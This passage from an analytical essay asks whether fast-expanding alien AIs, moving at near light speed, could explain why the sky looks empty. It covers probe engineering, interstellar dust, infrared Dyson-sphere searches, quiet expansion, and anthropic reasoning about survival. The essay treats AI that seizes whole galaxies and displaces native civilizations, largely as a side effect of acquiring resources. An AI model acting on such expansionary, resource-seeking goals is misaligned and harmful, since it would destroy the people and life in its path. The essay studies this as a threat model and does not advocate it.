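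The reply is also partly aimed at the claim that a silent sky means an AI is just behind its own light and about to arrive, which nobody needs to make. In the 45 silent places, no AI has started anywhere in the past light cone, so none had to set out at just the right moment to escape notice. Fronts from more distant or more recent origins may be on their way, but they could take a very long time to arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate that our descendants, if they expand as well, would meet another expanding civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

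The objectors still have a point. Any particular place is unlikely to be one of 61 survivors out of a million, and its chance of surviving falls rapidly as X grows. At 0.999c, for example, X could be more than 300 before survivors could expect to see even one front on average, but the chance that a given place had escaped them all would then be around one in 10¹⁴⁴. Speed can explain why survivors see nothing, but not why there are any survivors, so if survival counts as evidence, it favours a smaller X.

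### Why speed matters mainly between galaxies

The share 1 − v³/c³ applies to a universe that extends in every direction much farther than a front could have travelled. The result is very different for a galaxy, because a galaxy has an edge.

At a tenth of light speed, the formula gives 99.9%. In an endless universe, almost every AI that slow whose light had reached us would still be on its way. Inside the Galaxy, though, even a slow front would already have arrived for nearly all its possible start dates, as the example of an AI 50,000 light-years away showed. If an AI started 100,000 light-years away and moved at a tenth of light speed, we could see it coming for 900,000 years, out of five billion years of possible start dates.

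Raising the speed to 0.99c would shrink that window to about 1,000 years, but it would hardly change the share of possible start dates for which an AI arrives in time to displace observers like us. That share is 99.98% at a tenth of light speed and 99.998% at 0.99c. The hiding effect within a galaxy therefore does not require near-light speed, and near-light speed does not help explain why no AI from our own Galaxy has taken over the Earth. That part of the objection depends on whether we can treat our own survival as evidence.

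Speed matters more at greater distances. If the AI starts 10 million light-years away and moves at a tenth of light speed, we would see it coming for 90 million years, or about 2% of the same five billion years of start dates. If it starts a billion light-years away at that speed, we would see it for 80% of those start dates, because its light would have arrived while its front was still far off. At 0.99c from the same distance, that share drops to 0.2%. So a slow AI from a distant galaxy should leave plenty of surviving witnesses, while one moving at nearly light speed should leave few.

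### At the speed of light and above

As v approaches c, the visible window shrinks to nothing, and so does the part of the light cone where an AI could be visible to us without having already reached us. The chance that survivors see a silent sky rises to 1, whatever the value of X. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, no civilization sees any other when fronts move at light speed. At that speed, an empty sky would be no evidence about how often such fronts start, however good our telescopes were.

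Ships have mass, so they can approach light speed but not reach it. The visible edge of an occupied region can sometimes move faster than light, however, as Olson showed. This can happen if ships reach a galaxy long before they change how it looks. Let T be the delay between their arrival and the first visible changes. While the ships are at work, space stretches, so by the time the changes appear, the galaxies are farther apart than they were when the ships crossed between them. The visible edge therefore moves past the galaxies at a speed of

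v × a(t)/a(t − T).

The edge of the changed region can move faster than light without breaking any law of physics, because no signal travels with it. The ships passed through earlier, at less than light speed, and the changes start separately in each place. While the edge moves faster than light, observers see no sign of the AI until their own surroundings begin to change.

In Olson's example, with ships at 0.94c and a delay of 800 million years, fronts would by now have filled 98.8% of the universe and would be visible from only 2.5% of the rest. He calls the numbers needed for this effect rather extreme, but faster ships need a shorter delay. At today's rate of cosmic expansion, ships at 0.99c would need roughly 150 million years.

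A much shorter delay would be enough if the ships displaced the natives as soon as they arrived, rather than when the visible changes began. A delay of T would then postpone every visible sign of the AI by T without postponing the danger, so the window would be shorter by T. For an AI that starts a billion light-years away and moves at 0.99c, a delay of 10 million years would eliminate practically the whole window. Olson allows that much time for taking over a galaxy and considers it ample.

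Destruction might also spread at the speed of light itself. The empty space around us may be a *false vacuum*, meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If a bubble of a lower-energy state formed somewhere, it would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. Grace classed this sort of collapse of space as too big to be a filter. Hanson and colleagues, crediting the idea to Adam Brown, mention that a civilization might set off such a decay soon after it begins to expand, and note that this case requires expansion at light speed.

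A bubble of new vacuum would destroy matter instead of taking it over, so it would not be an expansionary AI in the usual sense, though an AI might set it off. No one could see it before it arrived. Olson's formulas apply to it with v, the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, set to 1. Cosmologists derived the original formula while studying bubbles of this kind.

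## Can an expansion front stay close to the speed of light?

The closer an expansion front's ships get to the speed of light, the harder the front is to see before it arrives. With X = 10, the share of surviving civilizations that see a silent sky falls from 74% at 0.99c to less than 1% at 0.8c.

### A probe for every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity could send a self-copying machine to every galaxy it could ever reach. They wanted to show that this is possible, not to predict how anyone would do it. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task.

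Their machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and the arms it builds with. Things that copy themselves can be even lighter, since an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They also considered a more cautious figure of 500 tonnes, the weight of a design from 1980.

A fixed laser or coilgun launches the probe, so the probe carries no fuel for getting up to speed. A coilgun uses magnets to fling an object down a long barrel. The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors that robots build around the sun by taking Mercury apart. The first collectors power the mining for the next ones, so the work speeds up, and Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling the whole planet would take 31 years.

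Stopping is harder, because there is no launcher at the other end. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry the fuel all the way, and the relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)].

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, u is the rocket's effective exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass that remains. The fuel requirement rises steeply as Δv approaches c. To stop the 30-gram machine from 0.8c, a fusion rocket needs a starting mass of about 14 tonnes, but from 0.99c it would need 1.3 billion tonnes. A fission rocket stopping from 0.99c would need a starting mass greater than Jupiter's, while an antimatter rocket would need only 3.2 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg rounded up the figures for the practical cases and paired each rocket with a speed from which it could stop.

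| Speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies within reach | Time for the swarm to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 0.8c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The same calculation run backwards helps the objectors' case. If civilizations elsewhere had launched such probes five billion years ago, the probes could have reached us from 77 million galaxies at 0.5c and from 388 million at 0.99c.

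Critics have doubted that a 30-gram machine could include a working fusion engine. With the 500-tonne machine instead, the swarm would need 11,400 years to power the fusion launches, still very little time on a cosmic scale. Others doubt that the launcher would work. Without it, the probe would have to use its rocket to accelerate as well as to slow down, which would square the ratio of starting mass to final mass. An antimatter probe for 0.99c would then weigh about 340 kilograms, and a fusion probe for 0.8c about six million tonnes.

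Braking is a more serious problem for the hiding argument. Of the three rockets, only the antimatter one allows a front fast enough to be well hidden, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider it the most speculative. It would have to store its antimatter for millions or even billions of years. A magnetic sail, which brakes against the target galaxy's magnetic field, would need no fuel, but they left it out of their calculations as too exotic. Without antimatter or a magnetic sail, their design supports a front at 0.8c, which is too slow to be well hidden.

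### Dust and gas

At 0.99c, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that an unshielded probe could survive and repair any smaller impact, but that a larger one would destroy it. To get one probe through on average, the number to launch is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies this gives about 31 probes, which they rounded up to 40.

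The exponential makes this result fragile. With ten times as many dangerous grains, R rises from 31 to about 700 trillion. It rises to the same value if the probe's frontal area is ten square centimetres instead of the assumed one. With a frontal area of one square centimetre, a five-kilogram probe as dense as water would be a rod 50 metres long.

Armstrong and Sandberg list dust and rocket efficiency as the two weakest points of their design. They warn that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group. That seems too pessimistic for a front that advances in short hops. By their formula, even with that much dust, only about one probe in 40 would be lost on a flight of 10 million light-years.

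One commenter in an online discussion of alien AI thought 0.5 to 0.7c was a realistic top speed, because faster ships need heavier shields against dust, are harder to stop, and take more energy for each further gain in speed. The commenter gave this outcome only about a 30% probability. Another sceptic, after reading the 2013 design, still thought it reasonable to allow a 30% chance that expansion is slower than 0.9c, because such a project would probably run into unforeseen difficulties.

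Dust is a real concern inside a galaxy. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated that dust would wear about half a millimetre off the surface of a craft moving at only 0.2c by the time it had swept through 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre. At the interstellar gas density used by Sandberg (2018) in *Space races*, 600,000 atoms per cubic metre, the craft would reach that point after about half a light-year.

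The gas is also a hazard, because it strikes a fast ship as a beam of radiation. At 0.99c, Sandberg's formula gives more than a megawatt per square metre, about 800 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. A magnetic shield can deflect charged particles but not neutral atoms. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) suggests first stripping the atoms of their electrons, perhaps with a layer of ice on the bow that the ship refreezes as dust wears it away. *Radiation Hazard of Relativistic Interstellar Flight* concludes that shielding against the radiation is not far beyond existing technology, but calls the erosion of the shield by dust a serious problem.

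Heat alone would not rule out a speed of 0.99c. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube-shaped probe would reach the melting point of iron only at about 0.997c, and a long, thin one could go faster.

There is far less to hit between galaxies than inside them. Armstrong and Sandberg put the density of intergalactic grains larger than a micron at about 10⁻³⁵ grams per cubic centimetre. Sandberg's figure for dust inside the Galaxy is about 600 million times higher, although it includes much smaller grains. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he notes that dust in the plane of the Galaxy is thick enough in some directions to block light. Leaving the Galaxy may therefore be harder than crossing the space between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from staging points some ten thousand light-years outside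 the Galaxy.

Dust is therefore a good reason to expect slow travel within galaxies, but a fairly weak reason to expect it between them. If the sceptical estimate were right, the hiding argument would mostly fail, because with half the universe occupied, 73% of surviving civilizations would see a front even if it moved at 0.7c, the top of the estimate's range.

### From the speed of a ship to the speed of a front

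Ships that stop to build more ships hold up the front. If they travel a distance L at speed v and then pause for a time τ before the next launch, the front's average speed is

v_eff = L / (L/v + τ).

If ships travel at 0.99c between neighbouring stars five light-years apart and pause for 50 years at each star, the front averages only 0.09c, because each hop takes about five years and the pauses take up most of the time. Wiley (2011) argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that a civilization of machines would start building the next ships as soon as it arrived. But even a one-year pause would reduce the front's average speed to 0.83c.

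The pauses hardly matter between galaxies. A hop of three million light-years at 0.99c takes just over three million years, so a 10,000-year pause lowers the average speed only to 0.987c. The pause would have to last about 300,000 years to bring the average down to 0.9c. This is why Olson can ignore the stops. Slow braking also matters little, since an extra 10,000 years spent stopping would lower the average by no more than a pause of the same length.

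The front stays close to the speed of light only if new ships leave soon after the first arrival in each galaxy. If the machines spent 10 million years taking over each galaxy before launching again, the front would average 0.23c over the same hops. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 31 years for dismantling a planet suggests that the machines could launch much sooner.

Hopping from galaxy to galaxy also lengthens the route slightly. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) measured the detour on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no hop longer than 60 million light-years. The shortest route to a galaxy was on average 1.1% longer than a straight line.

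The 1.1% longer route matters here because light travels in a straight line. Even if ships flew at practically light speed, the front would advance at only about 0.989c. With ships at 0.99c and the 10,000-year pauses, the front would average about 0.976c, and the share of the past light cone where an AI could be visible without having arrived would rise from 3% to 7%. Longer hops would straighten the route but expose each probe to more dust. A front may therefore be unable to reach speeds such as 0.999c, even if ships can.

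The stops do keep cosmic expansion from slowing the ships much. If the universe doubles in scale during a single flight, a ship launched at 0.5c slows to 0.28c, and one launched at 0.99c slows to 0.96c. Sandberg reports that a single launch at 0.5c can eventually reach galaxies about 4 billion light-years away, while stopping once every billion years extends this to 7.5 billion. The hops in Olson's model are much shorter, so the ships hardly slow down before they arrive.

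### Would all fronts move at the same speed?

Olson assumes that every front expands at the same speed because he expects a common physical limit, and Hanson and colleagues add that competition would push civilizations towards that limit.

Sandberg describes how such a race might go between two groups from the same civilization that want the same galaxies. The poorer group can send fewer probes and use the energy it saves to make them faster, but the richer one can do the same. Once both reach the physical limit, neither can go faster. Waiting for better engines can even help, since over a billion light-years a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Groups that prefer to expand slowly don't slow the front, because the fastest group gets everywhere first.

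Even an AI with no rivals has some reason to hurry, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. If its probes stop frequently, a front moving at 0.99c can eventually reach almost eight times as many galaxies as one moving at 0.5c. But going from 0.99c to 0.999c adds less than 3% to the total and takes about three and a half times as much energy per probe. A lone AI that wants resources should therefore travel fast, but it might not try to go much faster than 0.99c.

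An expansion that begins by accident may be different, because survey probes that turned into destroyers would start with whatever engines their builders had given them. Selection would then favour faster descendants, but only if copying errors can produce better engines.

Slow fronts would spoil the hiding effect even if they were much less common than fast ones. In the universe with X = 10 and fronts at 0.99c, 74% of surviving civilizations see a silent sky. That share falls to about 31% if the average past light cone also contains one origin of a front that moves at 0.5c, but only to 68% if the average is 0.1 slow origins. The argument therefore still works if some expansionary AIs are slow, but the slow ones have to be rare in absolute terms, not just relative to fast ones.

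### Inferring speed from silence

The engineering allows a wide range of speeds, and Hanson and colleagues try to narrow it using the silent sky. For each speed in their simulations, they count how many new civilizations see no others and how many see at least one. The ratio of the first count to the second shows how strongly a silent sky favours that speed, and anyone can multiply it by their own prior odds.

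In one of their scenarios, with expansion at half light speed, at least three-quarters of new civilizations can already see another, and below about a third of light speed the share is even higher. They point out that we can infer expansion speed from an empty sky only if we would have noticed the occupied regions. If those regions look only slightly different from the rest of the universe, we can't infer anything about speed from not seeing them.

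It may seem circular to infer from the silence that fronts are fast and then use their speed to explain the silence. We can check with an example. Suppose you think expansionary AIs are equally likely to be so rare that X is close to zero or common enough that X = 10. If they are common, you think their fronts are equally likely to move at 0.99c or 0.5c.

| Hypothesis | Probability before looking | Chance that survivors see a silent sky | Probability after seeing one |
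|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 50% | About 100% | 73% |
| Common, 0.99c | 25% | 74% | 27% |
| Common, 0.5c | 25% | 0.016% | 0.006% |

If expansion fronts are common, a silent sky should make you almost certain that they are fast, because few observers see a fast front before it arrives. But the silence also lowers the probability that fronts are common from 50% to 27%, because silence is even more likely if fronts are rare. Counting the silence as evidence for common, fast fronts over rare ones would therefore be circular.

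Hanson and colleagues avoid this mistake because they have a separate reason to think that expanding civilizations are common. By their estimate, humans appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, which would make sense if expanding civilizations will soon prevent later ones from arising. Their inference about speed is no stronger than that argument. The table also leaves out whether our own survival counts as evidence. Under SIA, our survival strongly favors low speeds, although Olson and Ord find that a search that detects nothing raises the estimate part of the way back.

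The engineering affects the result by changing the prior probability that a front is fast. Suppose the problems of braking and dust persuaded you that a front has only a 1% chance of reaching 0.99c and would otherwise move at 0.5c. After seeing a silent sky, you should still think that if fronts are common, they are probably fast. But the probability that they are common would fall from 50% to less than 1%, so the silence would be almost entirely evidence that fronts are rare.

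## Would occupied regions look different, and would their native observers be gone?

The visibility objection assumes that astronomers would notice an AI that had taken over whole galaxies, while the argument that a fast front would go unseen assumes that the AI leaves no native observers behind it. Either assumption could be wrong. If the second is, even a front moving at nearly light speed would leave many witnesses.

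### Waste heat and dimmed starlight

Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that this heat could reveal a civilization that surrounds its star with solar collectors, now called a Dyson sphere. The collectors would block some of the star's visible light and give off the same energy as infrared. Equipment at 300 K, about room temperature, glows most strongly at about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. If an AI built Dyson spheres around most of the stars in a galaxy, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

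*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) builds a search strategy on this energy balance. Once a civilization's energy use is steady,

starlight collected + other energy generated = waste heat + energy disposed of in other ways.

Astronomers usually assume that a civilization gets all its energy from starlight and releases it all as heat. A galaxy that loses 20% of its starlight to collectors should then emit the same amount of extra infrared, leaving its total output unchanged. But Olson suggests that an AI might run on tiny artificial black holes, in which case its galaxies could keep all their visible light and emit waste radiation as well.

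Natural dust makes the search harder because it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it in the infrared. Galaxies forming many stars are full of warm dust, and so are the surroundings of black holes that are swallowing gas. How much a search can rule out therefore depends largely on how well astronomers can account for the dust.

### What the infrared searches have found

The Ĝ project (short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used the WISE satellite's infrared map of the whole sky. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, surveyed about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared, and only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared that they could be turning more than 50%. Dust probably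 explains most of those 50. But a galaxy that had lost a tenth of its starlight to collectors could easily have looked like an ordinary dusty one.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated an upper limit on the waste heat from each of 19,617 nearby galaxies. They counted all of a galaxy's light at 12 or 22 micrometres as possible waste heat, including light from dust, and added a margin for measurement error. For collectors at 300 K, the typical limit was 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They conclude that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could be giving off waste heat equal to 21% or more of that starlight.

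The one-in-6,200 figure seems too strong. It is based on about 18,600 galaxies that are too faint in the infrared to be producing so much heat. Huang and colleagues leave out the other 1,000 or so, which are too bright for the method to rule this out, but any galaxy full of collectors would be among them. They had already removed galaxies with the infrared colours of a starburst or an active black hole, and they acknowledge that a real case would have similar colours. Their data do show that about 95% of the galaxies left after that removal contain nothing on that scale.

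The newest search, from August 2026, covers far fewer galaxies in much more detail. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, measured 129 nearby galaxies in 24 wavelength bands, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole, and found that adding a swarm of collectors did not improve the model's fit to the data for any of the galaxies.

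They tested what they could have missed by adding artificial swarms to the data and trying to recover them. In galaxies that have stopped forming stars, they could detect a swarm that took only 4–5% of the starlight, but in star-forming spirals it had to take about 20%. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms taking a quarter of their light.

Hot dust around a black hole can still be mistaken for a swarm. In the galaxy M77, a ring of this dust surrounds the central black hole. When Curtis and colleagues included a swarm in their model, it absorbed 18% of the starlight, but the ring alone could account for the same infrared. When they excluded the centre of the galaxy, the estimate for the swarm fell to 10%, with an uncertainty large enough to include zero.

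Even this method can find only enormous projects. By their estimate, astronomers using it in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, could confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years of the sun.

All three searches looked for fairly warm collectors. An AI trying to get the most work from starlight would keep its radiators cold, because a heat engine is more efficient when its exhaust is cooler. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by the astronomer Brian Lacki for the extreme case, a galaxy hidden behind an opaque screen barely warmer than the background radiation of space. Lacki found none among roughly three million galaxies. For galaxies like ours, his search reached about 2.3 billion light-years, but it could detect only completely enclosed galaxies.

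### How far the silence extends

Apart from Lacki's, these searches cover only nearby galaxies. Half of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied lie within about 280 million light-years of us, and 84% lie within about 380 million. Olson expects almost every expansion we could see to have begun within about 8 billion light-years, because at greater distances we see the universe as it was before advanced life had time to develop. A sphere with a radius of 380 million light-years has about one ten-thousandth the volume of a sphere with a radius of 8 billion light-years.

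A search limited to nearby galaxies can find only fronts that are about to arrive. If a front moves at 0.9c, it will reach us 42 million years after we first see it in a galaxy 380 million light-years away. At 0.99c, it will reach us after only 3.8 million years. At either speed, any front due later than this is still beyond the range of the search.

An example shows how much this leaves out. Ignoring cosmic expansion, an AI that set out five billion years ago at 0.9c could be visible now without having arrived if it started between 4.5 and 5 billion light-years away. For us to see it in a galaxy within 380 million light-years, its front must have got that close by 380 million years ago, when the light left. The AI must then have started between 4.5 and 4.54 billion light-years away, which is the innermost 7% of the original range by volume.

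If that share held for AIs of every age, with X = 10 and fronts at 0.9c, a perfect search out to 380 million light-years would find nothing about 83% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a perfect search of the entire past light cone. Lacki's search reaches about two-fifths of the same shell, but can detect only galaxies that an AI has completely enclosed.

The number of galaxies searched also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An AI that has filled one galaxy has already crossed interstellar space and shown that it wants distant resources, so Olson expects many such AIs to carry on to the next galaxy. We should therefore expect occupied galaxies to be clustered, most likely because a front has moved into our search range from farther away. Searching 100,000 galaxies is something like running 100,000 separate tests for AIs that stop at the edge of their galaxy, but it is closer to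 a single test of one neighbourhood for AIs that keep going.

Astronomers have not yet shown that the sky is silent at the distances where most of the volume lies. They would probably have noticed a region where every galaxy had gone dark, because it would leave a hole in their maps, but they could easily have missed one where every galaxy had lost a fifth of its light. This weakens the visibility objection, and with it the inference from an empty sky to fast fronts.

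### How large an occupied region would look

The best reason to think astronomers would have noticed these regions is their size. Olson calculated how large the nearest one should look for fronts moving between 0.1c and 0.9c. Wherever his model predicts that we should see one, its median size is within a factor of ten of 1% of the sky (about 2,000 full moons). When he chose the origin rate that best fits the date of our arrival, the median was 2.7% of the sky at 0.1c and 0.22% at 0.5c.

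Hanson and colleagues likewise find that visible regions typically look much larger than the Moon in the sky. In one of their scenarios, where the fronts move at half the speed of light, three-quarters of new civilizations can see a region at least 7 degrees across, or about fifteen times the Moon's width. They conclude that if a region looked clearly different, it would almost always be large enough to notice with the naked eye.

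The region would also look lopsided, because light from its near side left more recently, after the front had advanced farther. The near edge would appear three times as far from the starting point as the far edge if the front moved at half light speed, and 19 times as far if it moved at 0.9c.

A larger occupied region is easier to find, but only if the galaxies inside it look different from those outside. Olson suggests looking very deeply at many small patches scattered over the sky, in the hope that one includes part of an occupied region. If such a region covers 1% of the sky, about 300 random patches would have a 95% chance of hitting it. A region covering 0.22% would need about 1,400 patches for the same chance.

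He also expects better technology to make fronts faster, so fewer would be visible, but to allow more drastic changes to the galaxies they reach. We would see more slow fronts, but they would be harder to tell from nature. Hanson and colleagues suggest searching for long circular arcs where occupied regions border untouched space, which could reveal differences too subtle to have been noticed yet.

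### Quiet expansion

An AI might also spread without using much energy. Ivliev (June 2026) proposed in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that successful civilizations expand using small machines that hibernate for long periods, seldom communicate and take little from the places they visit. The paper contains no new observations and deals with our own Galaxy, where such probes would travel at 1% to 10% of light speed.

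Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light. Accelerating it to that speed takes about as much energy as a square kilometre in space receives from sunlight in nine hours. By launching one probe a year, a civilization could take 10,000 years to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

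He argues that these probes would be worth sending as a backup against extinction whenever the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the backup would save, exceeds the value of the resources they use. Because they use so few resources, even a small chance is enough. A cautious AI would also keep tight control over copying, since runaway probes would endanger everyone, including itself.

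Ivliev objects that Hanson and colleagues assume expanding civilizations are easy to see. If such civilizations are quiet, the lack of a visible front is much weaker evidence that no front exists. That is true, but it gives little support to the argument that fronts go unseen because they are fast. Machines that leave most matter alone are not taking over the regions they reach, so they are not expansionary AI in the relevant sense, and they have little reason to displace anyone. The natives would survive and see a silent sky no matter how slowly the machines had arrived.

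His case for backups also doesn't show that every expander would be quiet. He rejects the idea that all advanced civilizations stay at home, because a single exception could spread across a large region. The same objection applies to the idea that all expanders are quiet. A civilization might send quiet backups and still want more energy, and a few like that would be enough to make occupied regions visible.

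Like Hart, Ivliev takes the absence of quiet machines from the solar system as evidence that old civilizations able to send them probably never arose in the part of the Galaxy within reach of us.

### A delay before anything changes

The hiding argument is stronger if the AI displaces the natives immediately but changes how their galaxy looks only later. A delay of T between the two shortens the visible window by T. Ignoring cosmic expansion, observers closer to the starting point than T/(1/v − 1/c) therefore see nothing before the ships arrive.

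| Delay T | Unseen within this distance at 0.5c | At 0.9c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 1 million light-years | 9 million | 99 million |
| 10 million years | 10 million light-years | 90 million | 990 million |
| 100 million years | 100 million light-years | 900 million | 9.9 billion |

Even a delay too short to close the window completely can roughly halve it. For an AI that set out two billion years ago at 0.9c, the share of the past light cone from which we could see it before it arrived is 27% with no delay and 13% with a delay of 100 million years. At 0.99c, a delay of 10 million years cuts the share from 3% to 1.5%.

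A delay of a few million years is plausible, because filling a galaxy takes time. But an AI that travels between galaxies at 0.99c should not need 100 million years to fill one, so a delay that long would need another explanation.

The natives also have to disappear well before the visible changes begin. If the AI leaves them alone until it is ready to convert their star system, it delays their displacement by about as much as the visible signs. They then have nearly the full window to see the expansion coming, because changes that began earlier in other galaxies are already visible to them.

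An AI might deliberately wait far longer. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilizations may put off most of their computing until the universe is colder, when the same energy will allow more of it. This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of some animals. Critics have disputed the thermodynamics behind it and argued that waiting would waste opportunities. Stars would keep burning fuel in the meantime, so a waiting AI might have reason to dismantle them early, which would be visible.

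If the AI left stars and planets alone for billions of years, natives could evolve inside its territory without knowing it. They could then infer very little from their silent sky about how much of the universe was occupied, however fast the AI expanded.

### Why an AI might displace the natives

An AI could prevent native observers from evolving without being hostile, by using their planet as raw material or enclosing its star. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, so most planets that might one day produce observers will still have none when the AI arrives. To spare those future observers, the AI would have to leave the planet and enough of its sunlight alone for up to several billion years.

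Olson argues that more resources help with almost any goal, so accidents with carelessly designed AI could be among the largest things visible in the universe even if most alien species lived like monks. He also assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first gets all of it, because self-copying ships can fill a galaxy in less time than they take to travel between galaxies. Natives who had not yet left their planet would be unable to compete.

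On the other hand, sparing natives would take few resources. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the sun's light. An AI could collect nearly all the rest and still leave us our daylight, so it would need to value our survival only slightly to spare us. It might value us as something to study. Ivliev suggests that ethical civilizations would observe living worlds without landing on them and take materials from airless bodies instead.

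Hanson and colleagues allow that new civilizations might arise inside occupied regions, but leave these civilizations out of their model because they should be able to see that their region is occupied. That makes sense for modeling observers who see an empty sky like ours. But to judge how surprising our sky is, we also need to know how many natives live under a sky that is not empty.

### What happens if a few natives are spared

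Suppose that expansionary AI occupies 99% of space and that, without it, natives would now live in 100,000 places spread evenly through the universe. Of these places, 1,000 are in unoccupied space and 99,000 are in occupied regions. If the AI spares the natives in a tenth of the 99,000, then 9,900 of them still have observers. Of the 10,900 places with surviving natives, about 91% are in occupied regions, where the AI is visible.

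At most 9% of surviving natives can then have an empty sky, even if nobody in free space can see a front. If these survivors belong in our reference class, our empty sky is surprising again and counts against this picture of the universe.

The next table gives the share of surviving natives who live in occupied regions for other cases.

| Share of space occupied | 0.1% of natives there spared | 1% spared | 10% spared |
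|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 99% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If AI occupies half of space or less, as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the hiding argument could hold even if AI spared one native civilization in ten. If AI occupies nearly all of it, sparing even one in a hundred would undermine the argument.

In the earlier example with X = 10 and fronts at 0.99c, fronts had reached all but 61 of a million places, and 45 of those 61 saw a silent sky. If AI spared the natives in one occupied place in a thousand, about 1,000 more civilizations would survive, all of them surrounded by visible AI. The share of survivors with a silent sky would fall from 74% to about 4%. Fast fronts can therefore explain our empty sky in a crowded universe only if AI displaces the natives almost everywhere it expands.

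Natives could survive even if the AI were not kind to them. If AI spread unevenly and left pockets of its territory untouched, observers in those pockets would count in the same way, because they could see the occupied galaxies around them.

If the AI spares natives but also hides from them, our silent sky is not surprising. According to the zoo hypothesis, aliens know about us and deliberately keep us unaware of them. The idea is old. Ivliev notes that the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, writing in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, considered the possibility that more advanced civilizations think us unready for contact.

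Hiding thousands of occupied galaxies would be much harder than hiding a single visiting ship. The AI would have to either show the natives a false sky or give up most of its energy to keep every galaxy within range of their telescopes looking natural. Many independent AIs would all have to hide, because if some spared their natives without hiding, those natives could easily outnumber everyone who sees an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues assume that the zoo hypothesis is false. That is reasonable in a model of visible expansion, but we can't confirm it with telescopes, because a perfect zoo would look exactly like an empty universe.

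## Does our own existence count as evidence?

No expansion front has reached us, and we see none in the sky. Everyone agrees that seeing none is evidence. They disagree about whether our not having been reached is also evidence, because a front that reached us would have displaced us, leaving nobody to report it. How much a front's speed matters depends on whether our not having been reached counts as evidence.

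### Three treatments of the same data

Assume for now that displacement is complete and that astronomers would notice any front whose light has reached us. With X expected origins in our past light cone, the chance that no front has reached a given place is exp(−Xv³). The chance that people in an unreached place see no fronts is exp(−X(1 − v³)).

The objectors treat survival as ordinary evidence. They ask how likely a place like ours was to be both unreached and under an empty sky, so they multiply the two chances:

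exp(−Xv³) × exp(−X(1 − v³)) = exp(−X).

A faster front is less likely to be visible and still on its way, but more likely to have arrived already. These changes offset each other exactly, so the front's speed doesn't affect the combined probability of the two outcomes.

Defenders of the hiding argument take survival as given, so they drop the first factor and keep exp(−X(1 − v³)).

Someone who accepts SIA keeps both factors and also counts observers. If a fraction q of human-stage civilizations expand, then X origins imply X/q such civilizations, before subtracting those that expansion fronts prevent. A share exp(−X) of them survive and see nothing. The hypothesis then has weight (X/q) exp(−X), which is proportional to X exp(−X) for a fixed q.

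The next table compares the three treatments. The figures are arithmetic from these formulas, not published results.

| X | Survival counts as evidence (any speed) | Survival taken as given, 0.5c | Survival taken as given, 0.9c | Survival taken as given, 0.99c | SIA weight relative to X = 1 (any speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 92% | 97% | 99.7% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 76% | 97% | 1 |
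| 10 | 0.005% | 0.016% | 6.7% | 74% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 4 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 10³⁸ | 2 in 10¹² | 5% | 10⁻⁴¹ |

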